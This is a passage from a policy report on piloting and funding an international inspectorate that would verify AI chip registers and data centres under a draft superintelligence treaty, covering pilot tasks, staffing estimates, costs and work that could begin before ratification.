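| Full operation, after three years | 30 | $11.7 million a year | The whole mandate | A yearly review |

The pilot estimate assumes that employing each of the five people costs $150,000 a year, and adds $300,000 for images, data and computing. Governments would spend about $15 million in total before the unit was fully operational.

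In one pilot study, the team could build files on 20 known data centres. In a second, it could check a mock declaration with errors known only to a referee, such as a missing building or a doubled chip count. In a third, it could try to identify buildings from ten vague leads in local news. All five people should record how long each task takes. If a typical task took two weeks instead of slightly more than one, the medium unit would need about 28 analysts, and its founders should learn this before they agree on a budget.

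Three years would be much too slow if work began only when a treaty took effect. Under the draft superintelligence treaty, states must submit their first registers of AI chips within 120 days. A unit that opened on the first day would still be in its pilot when the registers arrived. New recruits might still be in training, since the IAEA's introductory course for new inspectors lasts six months. Hiring more people at once would not solve this, because experienced analysts would have to train them instead of working on the registers.

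### What could start before a treaty

Governments could begin the pilot now, because it needs only public information and a mock declaration. A university or independent research organisation could host it, preferably with money from several countries and advisers from both the United States and China. The host would have to follow the collection rules in the draft mandate from the start, or the inspectorate might inherit documents it was not allowed to use.

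Some of the first year's trial work could also start early:

- saving Chinese and American planning records before they disappear;
- building the public database of AI models, companies and data centres;
- preparing search terms in each language, and sets of documents for testing AI tools;
- negotiating image and data prices that a future inspectorate could also use;
- looking for language specialists and a lead analyst for China.

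The remaining work needs an agreement. Without one, staff would have no real declarations to check, no right to ask a state for an explanation and no international legal protection. Members of the pilot team should have to apply for permanent jobs in open competition, because governments that had no say in choosing them might otherwise refuse to accept the unit.

If the pilot began when treaty negotiations did and the treaty took effect two years later, the unit would by then have finished the pilot and 15 months of trial work. It would have 23 people, a working archive and files on the most important countries when the first registers arrived. Governments would have spent $8 million to $9 million. If the negotiations failed, governments would lose most of that money, although researchers could still use the database and the tested methods.

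Governments that find this too great a risk could pay for the pilot alone. For less than $1 million, they would learn how long the work takes and which sources are accessible. They could then prepare contracts and job descriptions during the negotiations and hire the core team when the treaty was signed, without waiting for it to take effect. If ratification took a year, the unit would still complete most of its first trial year before states had to declare anything.
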